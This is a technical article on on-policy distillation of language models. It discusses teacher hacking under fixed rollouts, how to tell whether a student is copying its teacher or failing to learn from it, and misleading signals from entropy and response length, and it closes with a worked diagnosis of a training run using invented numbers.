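With a fixed set of teacher-written responses, the student at first got closer to both the teacher and the oracle, then kept getting closer to the teacher while moving away from the oracle. Plotting one distance against the other gave a U-shaped curve. When a student with 77 million parameters learned from the same teacher, its distance to the teacher also rose on held-out prompts, which is ordinary overfitting.

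When either the teacher or the student generated new responses throughout training, both distances kept falling. When the student generated new text for only 10% of the batches, its distance to the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and 50% was enough to remove the problem. Limiting training to between one and three passes through fixed data also prevented the U shape.

Prompt diversity mattered even when the amount of data stayed the same. Tiapkin and colleagues cut the number of prompts to a fifth and used five responses to each one. The student ended up further from the oracle, but the two curves that developers normally have, training loss and distance to the teacher, hardly changed.

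One possible warning sign doesn't need an oracle. With fresh text, the student's distance to the teacher followed a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Suppose the distance is 8 at step 1,000 and 4 at step 4,000. The line would reach 2 at step 16,000, so a student still at 3 is above it. In the fixed-text runs, teacher hacking coincided with this kind of departure. But a change of learning rate or a student that has reached its capacity could also bend the curve, so a departure is a reason to test the student but doesn't prove teacher hacking.

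These results complicate the advice to use fixed rollouts to prevent loops, because repeated passes over fixed text can encourage teacher hacking. The experiments used tasks with short outputs, such as summarisation and translation, which leave little room for loops to develop.

### Copying the teacher or failing to learn from it

Opposite problems can cause the same drop in accuracy, and they need different remedies. Comparing divergence on the student's text with divergence on the teacher's text helps to tell them apart.

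| Outcome | Divergence on the student's text | Divergence on the teacher's text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher, including its errors | Low | Low | Moves towards the teacher's |
| Never acquires the teacher's behaviour | Changes little | Changes little | Stays near the start |
| Collapses into easy text | Low | Stops falling or rises | Falls, or rises less than it could |

Li, Zuo and colleagues give a clear example of copying. They used JustRL-1.5B as the student and the same model from before reinforcement learning as the teacher. Distillation worked as designed, but because the teacher was worse than the student, the student lost almost all the accuracy that reinforcement learning had added.

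They then replaced that teacher with R1-Distill-7B, which scored slightly higher than the student. The student's score fell to about the same level as before, along almost the same curve. On this student's text, the larger teacher evidently made much the same predictions as the smaller one. A teacher's test score is therefore not enough to show whether a student will improve by copying that teacher.

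A developer can check for copying by testing the teacher and student on the same problems and comparing their wrong answers. If the student increasingly gives the teacher's wrong answers, it needs a better teacher or an additional reward for correct answers. If its answers and token overlap have barely changed, a warm-up on the teacher's solutions is more likely to help.

### When KL and accuracy fall together

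In *Correcting or Continuing?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), training lowered the KL but did not improve the student's mathematics. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, the teacher was Qwen3-4B, and the 904 training problems were ones the student often or always failed. Some runs updated the whole student, while others froze it and trained only a soft prefix, a set of learned vectors placed before the prompt.

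| Training method | AIME 2024 before (%) | AIME 2024 after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prefix, teacher sees the solution | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| Soft prefix, ordinary teacher | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Whole student, forward KL | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Whole student, reverse KL | 46.7 | 36.7 |
| Whole student, reverse KL in TRL, average of three runs | 42.2 | 33.3 |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the prefixes. If the student has already made a mistake, the teacher predicts how to continue from it. Suppose two continuations are both wrong, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 60% and 40% while the student gives them 40% and 60%. Matching the teacher lowers the reverse KL from 0.08 to zero, but the solution is still wrong. The student's entropy is 0.67 before and after, so an entropy curve would stay flat. The paper doesn't report the students' entropy, so the example shows only that the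 mechanism doesn't require low entropy.

The evidence that training harmed the student is weaker than it looks in the table. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% when Yang, Zhang and colleagues retested it. The changes in the three TRL runs were −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. On AIME 2025, the students from the other two whole-model runs each solved one more problem than before.

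All eight configurations in the paper lowered accuracy, which gives a *p*-value of 0.0078 if each result is treated as an independent coin toss. But many used the same test problems, one had no teacher, and another trained directly on reference solutions. With only the five configurations in the table, the *p*-value is 0.063. The safer conclusion is that accuracy did not visibly improve as KL fell.

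A Qwen2.5 student trained with the same TRL software improved from 43.6% to 48.2% on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, which makes a general software fault less likely. That experiment used different models and easier problems, so it doesn't prove that choosing problems the student had failed caused the bad results. Training the same student on a mixture of problems it can and can't solve would be a useful test.

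Faulty grading can also create or hide a failure. In one evaluation, an apparent gain of 11.7 points shrank to 0.8 when the grader required a properly boxed answer. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, even the untrained student scored zero because its solutions were cut short. Developers should evaluate the original student with the same settings before trusting a change in accuracy.

### False alarms

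Lower entropy is not by itself a sign of failure. Reverse KL lowered entropy for every teacher that Zucchet and Linderman tested. When Li, Zuo and colleagues compared two sets of training problems, the student was more accurate with the set the teacher had trained on. Its entropy and token overlap curves would still have looked like warnings, since both were lower, entropy by a lot, because the student put more probability on fewer shared tokens.

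Responses to the same problem often become more alike as well. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* measured this by averaging the ten smallest distances between responses. The average fell in both runs, mildly in the successful one and much more sharply in the collapsed one.

Growing response length is also ambiguous, because it can reflect extra reasoning or just extra text. Li, Xue and colleagues trained Qwen3 students that answered directly. The teacher was the same model, run in either thinking or direct mode. With the thinking teacher, the average response grew by 155% and accuracy rose by 3.8 points. With the direct teacher, responses grew by 144% and accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

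Long responses and near-zero entropy can be signs of a real failure even when accuracy looks unaffected. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, a reverse-KL student with near-zero entropy scored 47.4% on MATH500, slightly above a forward-KL student's 46.4%. But the reverse-KL student averaged 8,189 tokens per response, against a limit of 8,192, while the forward-KL student averaged 2,031.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the reverse-KL student on a schedule that began with short responses and raised the length limit only while entropy on a held-out set stayed above a threshold. Accuracy rose to 61.4%, and the average response fell to 1,049 tokens. Averaged over four tests, accuracy rose by 3.6 points and Pass@k by 5.8, although accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly. The schedule also changed the training lengths, so entropy control may not explain the whole gain, but the original student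 could clearly have done better.

### Diagnosing one run

The numbers in this example are invented. A student learns mathematics from a fixed teacher through a sampled-token loss, with answers limited to 8,192 tokens. The developer tests the student on 500 held-out problems, with eight attempts at each. The teacher, tested separately, reaches the limit in 2% of its answers.

| Measurement | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
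|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Student's entropy | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Teacher's entropy on the same text | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Truncation rate (%) | 4 | 6 | 31 | 94 |
| Repetition rate (%) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 52 |
| Forward KL on teacher solutions | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy (%) | 22 | 31 | 32 | 25 |
| Pass@8 (%) | 41 | 50 | 47 | 33 |

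At step 200, the loss is still falling, accuracy is at its highest and the two entropies almost match. The drop in Pass@8 could be noise. Truncation is the exception, having risen from 6% to 31%, far above the teacher's rate. The developer should investigate in this order:

1. **Read the truncated responses and check the grader.** Here, most contain a correct boxed answer followed by more text. This explains why accuracy has held up, and suggests that the student has trouble stopping. If the responses ended in the middle of useful reasoning, the length limit might be too low.
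2. **Check the end markers.** Just after a finished answer, the student's probability for its own marker has fallen from 80% to 15%. The teacher gives that marker almost no probability and prefers a different one, which the student almost never produces. This mismatch is enough to explain the rise in truncation. The remedy is to treat the two markers as one action.
3. **If the markers match, check which tokens the loss covers.** A sampled-token loss has no fixed list from which probability can leak. With a top-k loss, the developer should compare the student's probability outside the list with the teacher's, and test a tail bucket if the student's is rising.
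4. **Score saved rollouts again.** The full reverse KL on the rollouts from step 100 was 0.12 at the time, and the step-300 student scores 0.14 on the same text. Its predictions there have got slightly worse, so the fall in training loss to 0.02 came entirely from the new text.
5. **If the cause is still unclear, check the teacher.** In self-distillation, repeating the run with a frozen teacher tests whether the moving teacher is responsible. With any teacher, ranking the initial student's responses by average advantage can reveal a preference for long or repetitive ones before training begins.

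The developer should stop at step 200, correct the markers and restart from step 100. Waiting for accuracy to fall would let training continue until most responses had become unusable. Luo and colleagues saw truncation and repetition jump within about 30 steps, so testing every 100 steps is too infrequent. Logging both at every step takes almost no extra compute, because the rollouts already exist. A sensible rule is to pause when either rate stays clearly above both the teacher's rate and the student's starting rate for several steps in a row, even if accuracy is still rising.
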